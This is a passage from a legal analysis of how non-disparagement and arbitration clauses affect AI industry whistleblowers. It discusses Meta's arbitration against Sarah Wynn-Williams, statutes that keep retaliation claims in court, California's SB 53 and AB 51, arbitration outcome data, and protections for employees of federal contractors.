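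The more serious danger for a worker with something to report is that the company can accuse her of breaking her promise not to criticise it. That is a dispute between the two of them, so the company can take it to arbitration without claiming that her report belongs there, and the arbitrator then decides how much she may say.

### Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams was director of global public policy at Facebook, now Meta, which also develops AI models. Most public details of her arbitration come from her *Complaint* (2026), which began her lawsuit against Meta on 25 June 2026. It presents her side, but it also quotes the contract and the arbitrator's order.

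Facebook dismissed her in August 2017, and she signed a severance agreement two weeks later. She says she had no real choice because she was still ill after a dangerous childbirth, she needed the health cover, and the company owed her more than $300,000 for business expenses. According to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*, Meta argues that she accepted a $780,000 payout and agreed to arbitrate disputes like this one.

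In the agreement, she promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments to any person or entity" about the company, its staff or its products. She also agreed to take disputes about the agreement to the AAA and to give up any money from a claim that a government agency brought on her behalf. That waiver looks like an employer's response to *Waffle House*, since the agency can still sue but the worker gets none of the money. She argues that it also unlawfully waives SEC whistleblower awards. This is debatable because the waiver covers claims brought on her behalf, and the SEC sues on behalf of the public.

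Before her memoir, *Careless People*, came out in March 2025, Wynn-Williams reported to the SEC on Facebook's dealings with China. She also went to the Justice Department that month. Meta learned of the book when the publisher, Macmillan, announced it on 5 March, and filed for emergency arbitration on 7 March. The emergency arbitrator held a hearing on 11 March, the day the book came out in the United States, and ruled the next day.

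Wynn-Williams was not at the hearing. She alleges that Meta sent notice only to a defunct email address from its old records, then sent the finished order to an address she used. Macmillan, her publisher, attended and argued that it had not agreed to arbitrate (Insurance Journal, 2025). The arbitrator accepted that he had no power over Macmillan, so the book stayed on sale. The same principle applied in *Waffle House*, and it would also protect a regulator.

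The arbitrator ordered Wynn-Williams to stop disparaging Meta, whether or not she believed her statements were true. She also had to stop promoting the book and, as far as she could, stop its distribution and retract her earlier criticisms. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED quoted his finding that Meta had "established a likelihood of success on the merits". Meta later told Fortune (2026) that an arbitrator had "already ruled" that the book broke her agreement. That overstates the emergency finding, which was only that Meta would probably win and was made without hearing from her.

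Meta is asking for $50,000 for each breach of the non-disparagement clause, so twenty critical remarks would cost her $1 million. It also wants other damages and the earnings from the book. In March 2026 it asked the main arbitrator to add a sanction of $1,500 for each violation of the interim order, citing events in Britain where she says she discussed neither Meta nor the book. In May she sat silently through a panel discussion at the Hay Festival. Meta asked for further sanctions over that appearance, partly because the other panellists had criticised the company.

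### Whether the order covered government

Read literally, "any person or entity" includes a senator and an SEC lawyer, but the order made an exception for statements that two sections of the severance agreement allowed. A CNN report carried by the Texas broadcaster KVIA quotes it as leaving her free to file a claim with a government agency "responsible for enforcing a law on behalf of the government".

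Her complaints to the SEC and the Justice Department seem to fit the exception. It is less clear whether the exception would let her volunteer information to an agency without filing a "claim", or answer an investigator's questions about someone else's claim. *Astra*, the First Circuit decision on settlements that blocked help to the EEOC, suggests that a court would not enforce a ban on such help. She lives in London and might want to approach a British regulator, but the exception covers only federal, state and local agencies.

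The main disagreement is about whether the exception allowed Wynn-Williams to speak to legislators. She argued that it did not, because Congress does not enforce laws. A Meta spokesperson said the company had no intention of interfering with her legal rights. The emergency arbitrator's view was closer to hers. On 31 March he refused to lift the order and, according to Wynn-Williams, suggested that she could not have "informal discussions with legislators in the United States and Europe". He was worried that they or their aides would repeat the book's contents to the public.

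Nine days later, on 9 April 2025, she testified before a Senate subcommittee anyway. Meta declined to comment when a reporter asked whether it would seek sanctions for her testimony. The sanctions requests she describes in her lawsuit concern public events, not the hearing. The arbitrator's remark was about informal conversations, so it may not have covered formal testimony. But much of what legislators learn comes from informal conversations, often before anyone schedules a hearing. She has since turned down invitations from the British and European Parliaments.

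So the order did not stop her from filing a complaint with a law-enforcement agency, but it plausibly stopped her from briefing a legislator. That outcome depended largely on one exception in an agreement written eight years earlier. The papers OpenAI gave departing staff in 2024 had no such exception, according to the whistleblowers who complained to the SEC.

### The challenge in federal court

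Wynn-Williams's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asks a federal judge in California to cancel the order and halt the arbitration. Both sides argued the motion in August. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, indicates that the order was still in force on 27 November. Wilkins's *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (2026) described her as still under it on 4 December. Neither account mentions a court ruling or a result from the full arbitration hearing planned for October.

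A court cannot vacate an arbitrator's order just because it is wrong. Section 10 of the Arbitration Act allows a court to vacate an award for corruption or fraud, for evident bias, for serious procedural misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, or because the arbitrator exceeded his powers. In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), the Supreme Court held that an arbitrator who has "even arguably" interpreted the contract stays within his powers, however bad the interpretation. Wynn-Williams therefore cannot get the order vacated by showing only that the arbitrator misread the non-disparagement clause.

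She argues instead that he granted a vague ban on speech that nobody has found unlawful, which no court could grant. But the First Amendment restrains government, and Meta is a private company enforcing a contract. Her motion cites *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), in which the Supreme Court treated judges' enforcement of racist housing covenants as government action. Later courts have seldom extended that reasoning to ordinary contracts. A worker forbidden to report to a regulator might do better with the public-policy defence, because the worker could point to a statute that sets out the regulator's duties.

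There is some precedent for cancelling only part of an arbitrator's order. In *Comedy Club v. Improv West* (2009), the Ninth Circuit cancelled part of an order that kept a company from opening comedy clubs across most of the country, because California law voids most agreements not to compete. It left the rest in place. Law360's *Tesla Keeps Part Of Arbitration Award In Battery IP Feud* reports that a federal judge in California more recently upheld part of an arbitrator's injunction against a Tesla supplier and sent other parts back to the arbitrator. A court could likewise strike a ban on speaking to the government without deciding whether the worker may promote a book.

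Wynn-Williams has two further arguments that most AI workers could not use. A 2022 federal law, the Ending Forced Arbitration Act, lets a person who alleges sexual harassment reject an arbitration clause agreed before the dispute, and she says her dispute with Meta relates to harassment she described in the book. She also argues that Meta must honour its public statements from 2018 and 2022 that it would not force harassment claims into arbitration or use non-disparagement clauses to stop staff discussing workplace conduct. If she loses on the second point, workers will have even less reason to rely on a company's public promise not to enforce a clause.

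### Getting to a judge in time

Courts often tell people to wait until an arbitration is over before challenging it. The Northern District of California's *Teleport Mobility, Inc. v. Sywula* (2025) recounts how a state court declined to intervene in an ongoing arbitration and told the man who had asked it to that his arguments belonged in a motion to vacate at the end. But a court may review an interim order earlier if it already binds someone. In *Pacific Reinsurance* (1991), the Ninth Circuit reviewed a temporary order because waiting for the final award would have made review pointless. A gag on a safety report is similarly urgent, since a warning about a model may be useless a year later.

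The worker also has to find the right court. Under *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022), a federal court generally can't hear a challenge to an award just because the underlying dispute involves federal law. *Feliu Case Summaries June 2026* (Feliu, 2026) describes a later Supreme Court decision that lets a federal court keep a case if it had jurisdiction when it decided whether to send the dispute to arbitration. Wynn-Williams relies partly on a statute about international awards because she lives abroad. The evaluator lives in the same state as her employer, so she would probably have to use a California state court.

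A worker would have three months after the award to serve a motion to vacate under federal law, or 100 days in California's state courts. Wynn-Williams filed more than fifteen months after the original order, but only two months after the main arbitrator declined to lift it. A company in Meta's position could object that such a filing was too late.

### If an order appears to forbid a report

The best time to protect a report is before the arbitrator signs an order. A worker who receives an emergency application should send a lawyer to the hearing, even at a day's notice, and ask for an explicit exception for any communication with a government agency or legislature. An exception for "filing a claim" is too narrow. Opposing the broader wording will embarrass the company, particularly if it has told the press that it respects whistleblowers' rights. She should also give her former employer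 an email address she reads, so that notice of an application reaches her.

If the order already exists, the worker can ask the arbitrator to clarify it. When Wynn-Williams did this, the main arbitrator confirmed in March 2026 that she could speak about subjects such as AI, but in April declined to explain what counted as promoting her book. A narrow question, such as whether the worker may give a named agency a written account of a particular incident, is harder for an arbitrator to avoid. Even a refusal would help the worker, because she could use it to show a judge that the order blocks a report.

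An arbitrator cannot jail a worker or hold her in contempt of court for disobeying an order. To enforce the order that way, the company has to ask a judge to confirm it, and the worker can raise the public-policy defence there. In the meantime she still risks money, since the arbitrator may count each breach in the final award. Disobeying the order becomes much riskier once a judge has confirmed it, because courts can punish people for violating an injunction even if it is later found invalid. She should therefore get it changed before doing anything it forbids.

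She can also ask the regulator to step in. The order does not bind an agency that was not part of the arbitration, and the agency can subpoena her evidence, which puts her in a far stronger position than volunteering it would. The SEC could treat the company's attempt to enforce such an order as a new violation of Rule 21F-17. In *Astra*, the EEOC itself went to court, which spared the former employees the cost of the case and the risk of being the first to break their agreements. Before an agency can help, the evaluator may have to tell it that the order exists, which her lawyer can usually do without describing the incident.

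## Whether a worker punished for reporting can be sent to arbitration

An arbitration clause matters most after the company has punished someone. If the evaluator writes to the Attorney General and her employer fires her two weeks later, she has a legal claim of her own, and the clause covers this kind of dispute. Whether a judge must send her to an arbitrator depends on which statute she sues under. A few federal statutes keep retaliation claims in court whatever the worker signed, but Dodd-Frank and SB 53 do not.

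### The default rule

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Epic Systems Corp. v. Lewis* (2018), judges must enforce an arbitration agreement as written unless Congress has shown a "clear and manifest" intention to override the Federal Arbitration Act. Stephen Morris, a junior accountant at Ernst & Young, had agreed to arbitrate disputes with the firm individually, but he sued over unpaid overtime on behalf of himself and his colleagues. He argued that federal labour law, which protects employees who act together, gave them a right to sue together. The Court rejected his argument 5–4.

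Very few statutes pass that test. The majority noted that the Court had rejected every earlier claim that another federal statute conflicted with the Arbitration Act, except in one case that it later overruled. One of those statutes, on credit repair companies, mentioned a "right to sue" and declared any waiver of its protections void, but the Court still required consumers to arbitrate. A worker therefore can't assume that a statute giving her a "civil action" lets her avoid arbitration, because in practice Congress has to mention arbitration for a statute to have that effect.

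*Epic Systems* also affects workers whom a company punishes as a group. If the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had signed a clause like Ernst & Young's, each would have to arbitrate any claim alone, even though much of the evidence would be the same. Justice Ginsburg's dissent called the decision "egregiously wrong", mainly because workers with small wage claims would not find them worth pursuing alone. An AI researcher with a large equity grant has more at stake, but she too would lose the chance to share a lawyer and witnesses.

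### Statutes that keep the claim in court

The table shows what happens to a retaliation claim if the worker signed an arbitration clause before the dispute arose.

| Law | Who can use it | Operative words on arbitration | Where the claim goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 18 U.S.C. 1514A(e) | Mostly employees of public companies who report shareholder fraud or similar wrongdoing | "No predispute arbitration agreement shall be valid or enforceable" if it covers a dispute "arising under this section" | Court |
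| Commodity Exchange Act, 7 U.S.C. 26(n) | People who report commodities violations to the federal regulator | The same words | Court |
| Consumer Financial Protection Act, 12 U.S.C. 5567(d) | Employees of consumer finance companies | Nearly the same words, but only "to the extent that" the agreement covers such a dispute | Court, with a limited exception |
| Ending Forced Arbitration Act, 9 U.S.C. 402 | People alleging sexual harassment or assault | A similar bar "at the election of the person alleging" the conduct | Court, if she chooses |
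| Dodd-Frank Act, 15 U.S.C. 78u-6(h) | People who report securities violations to the SEC | None | Arbitration |
| SB 53, California Labor Code 1107.1 | Covered employees of frontier developers | None | Arbitration |

Sarbanes-Oxley is the most useful of these for AI workers. Under the U.S. Code, a worker cannot waive the Act's rights and remedies through any agreement or condition of employment. *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections* (Broad-Cavanagh, 2024) stresses that the worker can take her case to a jury even if she signed an arbitration clause. Anthropic's employees gained this right when the company went public in November.

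The Commodity Exchange Act covers federally regulated prediction markets as well as commodities like wheat and oil, so it can apply to AI workers. An employee might discover that colleagues are using secret launch dates to bet on one of these markets. If she reports them to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and her company fires her for it, she may have a claim that the company can't force into arbitration. The U.S. Code's *Title 7—Agriculture* gives her two years to sue for her job back and her lost pay. The CFTC's rule, *Nonenforceability of certain provisions waiving rights and remedies or requiring arbitration of disputes*, also bars forced arbitration of these claims. It forbids anyone to impede communication with the agency's staff, much as Rule 21F-17 does for the SEC.

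For employees of federal contractors, a separate statute forbids waiving its remedies but does not mention arbitration. The U.S. Solicitor General (2022) told the Supreme Court that this wording is enough to keep their claims in court.

The 2022 law on sexual harassment can help a safety whistleblower who has also been harassed to stay out of arbitration. The U.S. Code's *No validity or enforceability* (2023) uses the word "case" rather than "claim", and a California appeal court has read "case" to mean the whole lawsuit. According to Proskauer's *Sexual Orientation Harassment Claim is Immune From Arbitration Under the EFAA*, the court refused to send the employee's other claims to arbitration.

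Proskauer's *Court Limits Get Out of Arbitration Free Card for Implausible Sexual Harassment* reports that most courts require a plausible allegation of harassment to avoid arbitration, while others require only that the allegation not be frivolous. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Manager Must Arbitrate Reprisal Claim Over Sex Bias Reports* (2025) describes a former Meta employee who had to arbitrate her retaliation claims because a federal judge in Manhattan found that she had not adequately alleged sexual harassment.

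### Why Dodd-Frank claims go to arbitration

The table lists Dodd-Frank among the laws whose retaliation claims can be sent to arbitration, even though Dodd-Frank added the arbitration bar to Sarbanes-Oxley. The bar covers only disputes arising under "this section", meaning the section of Sarbanes-Oxley that contains it, so it does not cover retaliation claims brought under Dodd-Frank.

Boris Khazin reviewed financial products at the brokerage TD Ameritrade. He told his supervisor that the company had priced one of them in breach of securities rules. When she asked what a correction would cost, he answered that it would save customers $2 million and cost the company $1.15 million in revenue. By his account, she told him to leave the price alone and stop emailing her about it, and the company later dismissed him over a billing irregularity that turned out not to exist. He sued under Dodd-Frank.

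In *Boris Khazin v. TD Ameritrade Holding Corp, et al* (2014), the Third Circuit sent Khazin's Dodd-Frank retaliation claim to arbitration. The statutory bar on arbitration applies to disputes "arising under this section", meaning section 1514A of title 18, which contains the Sarbanes-Oxley claim. Congress put the Dodd-Frank claim in a different title of the Code. Khazin argued that an Act as large as Dodd-Frank was bound to contain accidental gaps. The court thought an accident unlikely, since Congress had added arbitration bars to three other whistleblower laws in the same Act, and the Sarbanes-Oxley amendments sat right beside the new Dodd-Frank claim.

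Khazin also relied on the part of the Securities Exchange Act that voids agreements to waive compliance with the Act. That argument failed too, because the Supreme Court had held in 1987 that this provision protects the worker's substantive rights, which an arbitrator can also enforce, and not the right to have a judge decide the case.

The Second Circuit reached the same result in 2019 in *Daly v. Citigroup Inc*. Both courts noted other differences between the two claims: a Dodd-Frank claimant can recover double pay and can sue without going to the Labor Department first. The Third Circuit suggested that such differences might explain why Congress treated arbitration differently. This reasoning is weak because the commodities claim, which Congress created in the same Act, also lets the worker sue immediately, yet Congress barred arbitration there. The double pay might be the reason, but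 neither court found any evidence that Congress allowed arbitration in exchange for it. The argument from the text is much better and is enough to decide the case.

Congress could fix this with a one-sentence law. Kramer Levin's *The Evolving Landscape of Whistleblower Claims Under Dodd-Frank* (2019) describes a Senate bill that would have sent these claims to court, but the bill did not pass into law.

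A worker at a public company may be able to choose between arbitration and a jury trial by choosing which law to sue under. Suppose an Anthropic employee reports a possible fraud to the SEC, loses her job and is out of work for a year at a salary of $400,000. Under Dodd-Frank she could recover twice her lost pay, or $800,000, but an arbitrator would decide the case. Under Sarbanes-Oxley she could recover $400,000, plus compensation for other harm, and have a jury decide. Trevor Murray, whose case against UBS later reached the Supreme Court, first sued under Dodd-Frank, and a judge sent that claim to arbitration in 2014. He then sued under Sarbanes-Oxley and received a jury trial.

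As long as OpenAI is privately held, an employee it fires for reporting to the SEC will probably have to bring her Dodd-Frank claim in arbitration.

### When one dismissal produces several claims

Most fired whistleblowers have more than one claim, and a judge may send some of the claims to arbitration and keep the rest. Erin Daly, an assistant vice president in Citigroup's private bank, told the bank's lawyers and personnel staff in November 2014 that her supervisor kept demanding confidential market information to pass to favoured clients. The bank fired her less than two weeks later. She sued for sex discrimination and retaliation, and argued that her other whistleblowing claims should stay in court with her Sarbanes-Oxley claim because they all arose from the same events.

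The Second Circuit refused to treat all of Daly's claims alike, because an earlier Supreme Court ruling requires judges to separate the claims that belong in arbitration from those that do not. Daly then lost the one claim that could have stayed in court because she had not complained to the Labor Department within 180 days. She filed her lawsuit almost two years after her dismissal. This deadline is easy to miss because ordinary employment claims often allow a year or more. An Anthropic employee dismissed on 1 December 2026 would have until 30 May 2027 to complain.

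Five years earlier, a federal court in Puerto Rico had ruled more favourably for an employee. In *Stewart v. Doral Financial Corp.* (2014), as summarised in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX)* digest, a bank's chief accountant kept his contract claims in court because they were intertwined with his Sarbanes-Oxley claim. Read literally, the statute supports this result, because it invalidates the whole agreement if it covers whistleblower disputes, whereas the consumer finance law invalidates an agreement only "to the extent that" it covers them.

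The Fourth Circuit limited the literal reading in *Santoro v. Accenture* (2014). An account executive who had not reported any wrongdoing argued that he did not have to arbitrate his age discrimination claims because his arbitration clause made no exception for whistleblowers. The court rejected this argument, which would have voided the arbitration agreements of many public companies. A company can also avoid the problem by writing an exception into its arbitration agreement. Citigroup's policy excluded disputes that a statute makes unsuitable for arbitration, so it never required Daly to arbitrate the Sarbanes-Oxley claim. AI developers that have recently gone public have an obvious reason to copy that exclusion.

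### Why California cannot ban the clauses

California has tried to stop employers from making arbitration a condition of a job. Governor Jerry Brown vetoed bills in 2015 and 2018 because he thought federal law overrode them. His successor, Gavin Newsom, signed a third bill, AB 51, in 2019.

Earlier state laws had failed because they made arbitration agreements unenforceable, which the Arbitration Act forbids. AB 51 tried to avoid this problem by leaving the agreements enforceable and punishing employers who insisted on them. An employer who refused to hire someone unless she agreed to arbitrate certain employment claims would commit a misdemeanour, but could still enforce the agreement if she signed it.

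Business groups sued before AB 51 took effect. In the Ninth Circuit's *Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2023), two of the three judges held that the federal Arbitration Act preempts, or overrides, AB 51. Their main reason was that California lets employers impose many other non-negotiable terms, such as rules on pay and drug use, so a special penalty for terms that give up the right to sue puts arbitration at a disadvantage. The majority also worried that if a state could make it a crime to form an arbitration agreement, it could defeat the federal Act without voiding any agreements.

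Judge Lucero dissented on the grounds that arbitration has to be voluntary and that AB 51 dealt only with what employers did before any agreement existed, according to the summary in the Ninth Circuit's *Chamber of Commerce of the US, et al v. Rob Bonta* (2023). His view of working life is more realistic than the majority's, because someone with one job offer and a standard contract has not meaningfully chosen arbitration. But the Supreme Court has never required the kind of free choice he had in mind, and the majority's result fits the Court's recent decisions better.

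The panel had ruled mostly the other way in 2021. According to Pillsbury, the panel withdrew that opinion to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in *Viking River*, which again favoured arbitration. The 2023 ruling upheld a temporary injunction against enforcing AB 51, and a district judge made it permanent in January 2024.

AB 51 also protected the right to notify a state agency or prosecutor of a violation, but courts blocked that protection along with the rest of the law. The state can restore it separately, because a ban on contracts that forbid reports to government does not single out arbitration. SB 53 contains such a ban for frontier developers. California can protect the evaluator's letter, but it can't guarantee her a trial if her employer fires her for writing it. Only Congress can do that, and pending bills would, including one for AI whistleblowers and a draft for workers generally,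 the U.S. House of Representatives' *Restoring Justice for Workers* (2026).

### Claims under SB 53

The whistleblower section of SB 53 seems to have been written with lawsuits in court in mind. The California Labor Code refers to "a civil action", lets the court award legal fees, and puts a heavy burden of proof on the company once the worker shows that her report contributed to her punishment. But the section doesn't mention arbitration or prohibit waivers of its remedies. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that the section's ban on restrictive agreements covers only those that prevent a disclosure, and an arbitration clause does not prevent one.

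Even an express bar on arbitration would probably have failed after *Bonta*. So if the evaluator qualifies for SB 53's protection and signed an ordinary arbitration clause, she should expect to arbitrate her claim. The same is true of claims under California's general whistleblower law. In *Khazin*, a New Jersey court likewise sent the state-law claims to arbitration before the federal courts considered the Dodd-Frank claim.

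The arbitrator has to apply SB 53's burden of proof and can award the same remedies as a court. The evaluator may also be able to go to court straight away, because the statute lets a covered employee ask a superior court for a temporary injunction, such as an order putting her back in her job, if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether the punishment will frighten other employees into silence, and the company can't suspend the order by appealing.

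California's arbitration law separately lets people who have agreed to arbitrate ask a judge for temporary help, but only if the final award might otherwise come too late to be useful. The company would say the evaluator has to meet this stricter test. She would answer that a safety evaluator who gets her job back after a year has lost access to the systems she was worried about.

Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while the employee can sue for damages, an injunction and legal fees. An arbitration clause affects the employee's claim but not the Attorney General's.

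A lawsuit against xAI shows how far a worker can depend on state law. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, an engineer, says he complained repeatedly to his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety while building its Grok chatbot. xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders. He sued in Santa Clara County in June 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026). The American Bazaar (2026) adds that in his complaint Kim mostly blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who has since left, and not Elon Musk.

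When Kim lost his job, xAI was still private and SB 53 had not taken effect, so neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor SB 53 is likely to help him. If he signed an arbitration clause, xAI can ask the judge to enforce it. Filing in court first still benefited him, because his allegations became public that day and will stay public even if an arbitrator decides whether they are true.

### What California workers have left

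A worker can object that the arbitration agreement itself is unfair. *Epic Systems* left this defence, known as unconscionability, in place because it applies to every kind of contract. The leading California case is *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services* (2000). The state Supreme Court held that an employer who requires arbitration of rights that an employee can't waive must provide:

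- a neutral arbitrator
- enough access to evidence for her to prove her claim
- a written decision
- every remedy that a court could award
- payment of any costs that she would not face in court

The court also looks at how the company obtained her agreement and how one-sided the terms are. The more pressure there was to sign, the less unfair the terms have to be for the court to refuse enforcement. In *Armendariz*, the court refused to enforce an agreement that capped the employees' damages and made them arbitrate claims over dismissal while leaving the employer free to sue them.

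The one-sidedness argument matters to AI companies because technology contracts often send employment claims to arbitration but let either side go to court over trade secrets. This exception mainly helps employers, who are more likely to bring trade secret claims. California courts have objected to such terms. But a judge can usually strike out an unfair term and enforce the rest, so a worker who proves a term unfair may still have to arbitrate, though under fairer rules. She also can't avoid arbitration by objecting that it has no jury, since *Epic Systems* rules out objections to the basic features of arbitration.

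The evaluator can instead complain to the state Labor Commissioner, normally within a year of the retaliation. The Commissioner can investigate and order the company to reinstate her and pay her lost wages. SB 53's rules on injunctions refer to the Commissioner's citation process, which suggests the legislature expected the agency to handle some of these cases. Under *Waffle House*, her arbitration clause should not bind the agency. The main drawback is delay, and she can't make the agency hurry or decide how it runs the case.

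The last route is the Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf. The California Labor Code (2025) gives the judge the same discretion over penalties as the state's labour agency has. The California Supreme Court held in *Adolph v. Uber* (2023) that an employee can still pursue the part of her claim about her colleagues in court, even if the part about her own treatment goes to arbitration under *Viking River*.

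This kind of suit works better against an unlawful contract term than against a single dismissal. If a frontier developer made 300 covered employees sign a term forbidding protected reports, the Act's default penalty of $100 per employee per pay period could reach $780,000 over a year if they were paid every two weeks. For one employee, the penalty would be $2,600, most of which would go to the state. Nobody yet knows whether courts will allow such a suit under SB 53. The company would argue that the legislature left penalties to the Attorney General.

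### What the worker gains and loses

The best-known figures on arbitration outcomes come from Alexander Colvin, a labour relations scholar at Cornell. He studied 3,945 employment cases that the American Arbitration Association handled between 2003 and 2007, all under clauses that employers had written. He compared the results of the cases that ended in an award with the results of employment trials in earlier research.

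| | Arbitration | Federal court trials | State court trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee won | 21% | 36% | 57% |
| Median award when she won | $36,500 | $176,426 | $85,560 |
| Average time to a decision | 362 days | 709 days | 818 days |

These figures suggest that arbitration takes about half as long as litigation and pays employees much less. Colvin also found that employees did worse when the employer had used the same arbitrator before. This is troubling because the arbitrator may get more work from the company but almost certainly won't from the employee.

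The comparison is not quite fair to arbitration, because judges throw out many employment cases before trial and the ones that reach a jury tend to be strong. Arbitrators dismiss fewer cases early, so they hear more weak ones. A 2019 study published by the US Chamber of Commerce, whose lawsuit defeated AB 51, counted more of the cases that end without a trial. It found that employees won 32% of the time in arbitration and 11% in court, and that their average award was higher in arbitration. The Chamber has an obvious interest in that result, but its point about early dismissals is sound.

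We can't learn much about AI researchers from either study. Most claimants in Colvin's study earned modest salaries, and the highly paid ones won more often. A researcher who has lost several million dollars in equity can find a good lawyer for either court or arbitration. Someone with a $40,000 claim often couldn't realistically bring a case without arbitration, which is the most persuasive argument its defenders make.

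But few employees seem to take their claims to arbitration. Cynthia Estlund, a law professor at New York University, estimated in 2018 that employees bring fewer than 2% of the claims one would expect from the number who have signed arbitration clauses. Some may settle quietly, but many probably give up or never find a lawyer willing to take the case.

The costs of arbitration may favor the worker. In California, the company must pay the arbitrator, who can charge more than $1,000 an hour, and a company that deliberately withholds the fees can lose its right to arbitrate. The worker still has to pay her own lawyer unless she wins.

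Access to evidence matters more in a retaliation case than in most others, because the worker has to show why the company acted, and the company holds the emails and chat messages. Arbitrators usually allow fewer witness interviews and document requests than judges do. *Armendariz* entitles the worker to enough evidence to prove her claim, but the arbitrator decides how much is enough. These limits also help her when the company wants to search her messages for contacts with journalists.

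The limits on appealing an arbitration award also bind the company, which helps the worker if she wins. UBS dismissed Trevor Murray in 2012. A jury awarded him about $900,000 in 2017, and he won in the Supreme Court in 2024. A year later the Second Circuit threw out the verdict for a second time and ordered a new trial. A worker in his position might reasonably have preferred a smaller award from an arbitrator in 2014. The Supreme Court in *Epic Systems* described arbitration as "quicker, more informal, and often cheaper", and Murray's 13 years in court illustrate what its supporters want to avoid.

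Secrecy is harder to weigh because some workers want it. A public lawsuit against one AI laboratory may discourage others from hiring them. Secrecy also lets both sides discuss security flaws without publishing them. California requires arbitration providers to post data about employment cases, including the employer's name and who won, so outsiders can sometimes learn the result, but they won't learn what the worker reported, even if the worker was right about the danger.

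McWhorter (2019) proposes a compromise that would keep arbitration but limit the contexts in which employers can require it and reform how it works. For AI retaliation claims, the most useful reform might be to publish decisions with the technical secrets removed. Arbitrators' rulings don't bind anyone in later cases, and most remain unpublished. This does little damage in an area such as overtime pay, where courts have decided thousands of cases. But SB 53 is less than a year old, and key phrases such as "specific and substantial danger" mean little until someone applies them to real facts. If arbitrators decide most of the early cases in private, lawyers for both the next evaluator and the company will have to guess what those phrases cover.

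## Protections for people working on federal contracts

Most of the federal rules described so far protect a worker only if she reports that somebody may have broken the law. Two statutes on federal contractors also protect reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if the danger breaks no law. An AI worker can use them only if her employer does business with the US government, which most of the leading American developers have done.

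Section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code covers work for civilian agencies, and section 4701 of title 10 covers work for the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard. Both forbid companies to punish workers for making protected disclosures. A separate procurement rule limits the confidentiality agreements that contractors may ask their staff to sign.

### Which AI developers hold federal contracts

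By July 2025 the Defense Department had made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In the following months the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for civilian agencies, arranged for agencies to use models from the same four companies for a dollar or less. xAI's arrangement runs until March 2027.

In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on their military use. The company challenged the government's measures in court. Its employees should therefore check which contracts were in force before relying on these statutes. OpenAI agreed that same week to supply models for the Defense Department's classified networks. Google still had military contracts in October, when Sofia Liguori resigned over them.

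OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 defence agreements were "other transactions", a flexible arrangement for prototypes that procurement law does not treat as an ordinary contract. Section 4701 defines "contract" and "grantee" without mentioning other transactions, so a company could argue that such an agreement doesn't give its staff the statute's protection. The argument fails if the company also holds an ordinary contract with the department, or supplies its model through a firm that does. Anthropic, for example, has reached government customers through Amazon and Palantir.

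### What a worker may report, and to whom

Congress passed section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code as a trial in 2013 and made it permanent in 2016. It protects employees of contractors, subcontractors, grantees and subgrantees, so a researcher at a nonprofit that tests models with a federal grant has the same protection as an engineer at a company that sells them.

The text also mentions personal services contractors, individuals whom an agency hires by contract but supervises much like its own staff. Read literally, it protects the *employees* of these contractors, though the contractors seldom have employees. A 2016 House of Representatives report describes the change as extending protection to the contractors themselves, which is surely what Congress meant.

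The worker must reasonably believe that her information is evidence of one of the following:

- gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant
- a gross waste of federal funds
- an abuse of authority relating to a federal contract or grant
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety
- a violation of a law, rule or regulation related to a federal contract or grant

She can report to a member of Congress, a congressional committee representative, or the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress. She can also go to an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), a federal employee who oversees the contract, the Justice Department or another "law enforcement agency", or a court or grand jury. The California Attorney General probably counts as a law enforcement agency, since the text doesn't require the agency to be federal.

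A Commerce Department scientist who tests AI models probably isn't on this list, unless she also oversees the contract. The trade-secret immunity would let a worker give her a confidential document, but these statutes might not protect the worker's job afterwards. Journalists and private evaluators such as METR aren't on the list either.

Unlike Dodd-Frank, both statutes protect internal reports, but only those made to a manager or other employee with "the responsibility to investigate, discover, or address misconduct". The evaluator told her manager, who may run a research team without having that responsibility. She would be safer sending the same account to the company's compliance office.

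### How closely the danger must relate to the contract

If a developer sells a chatbot to one agency and an employee reports a danger from a different model that no agency uses, both statutes seem to protect her. Section 4712's items on mismanagement, abuse of authority and legal violations each mention a federal contract or grant, but its item on danger does not. Title 10 of the U.S. Code separates them even more clearly, with the contract-related items for the Defense Department and NASA in two paragraphs and danger in a third. Congress evidently knew how to require a link to a contract, but it did not require one for reports of danger.

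The company's best reply is that section 4712 has workers complain to the inspector general of "the executive agency involved", and it is hard to say which agency is involved if the danger has nothing to do with any agency's contract. It could also argue that Congress cannot have meant one small sale to the government to protect safety reports by all of the company's employees.

The worker's reading fits the statute's text better. The agency "involved" can be the one that has a contract with her employer, and Congress may well have wanted to stop the government's suppliers from punishing people who warn of dangers. But a judge could find the company's argument about purpose persuasive, so a worker who can connect the danger to a contract should say so in her report.

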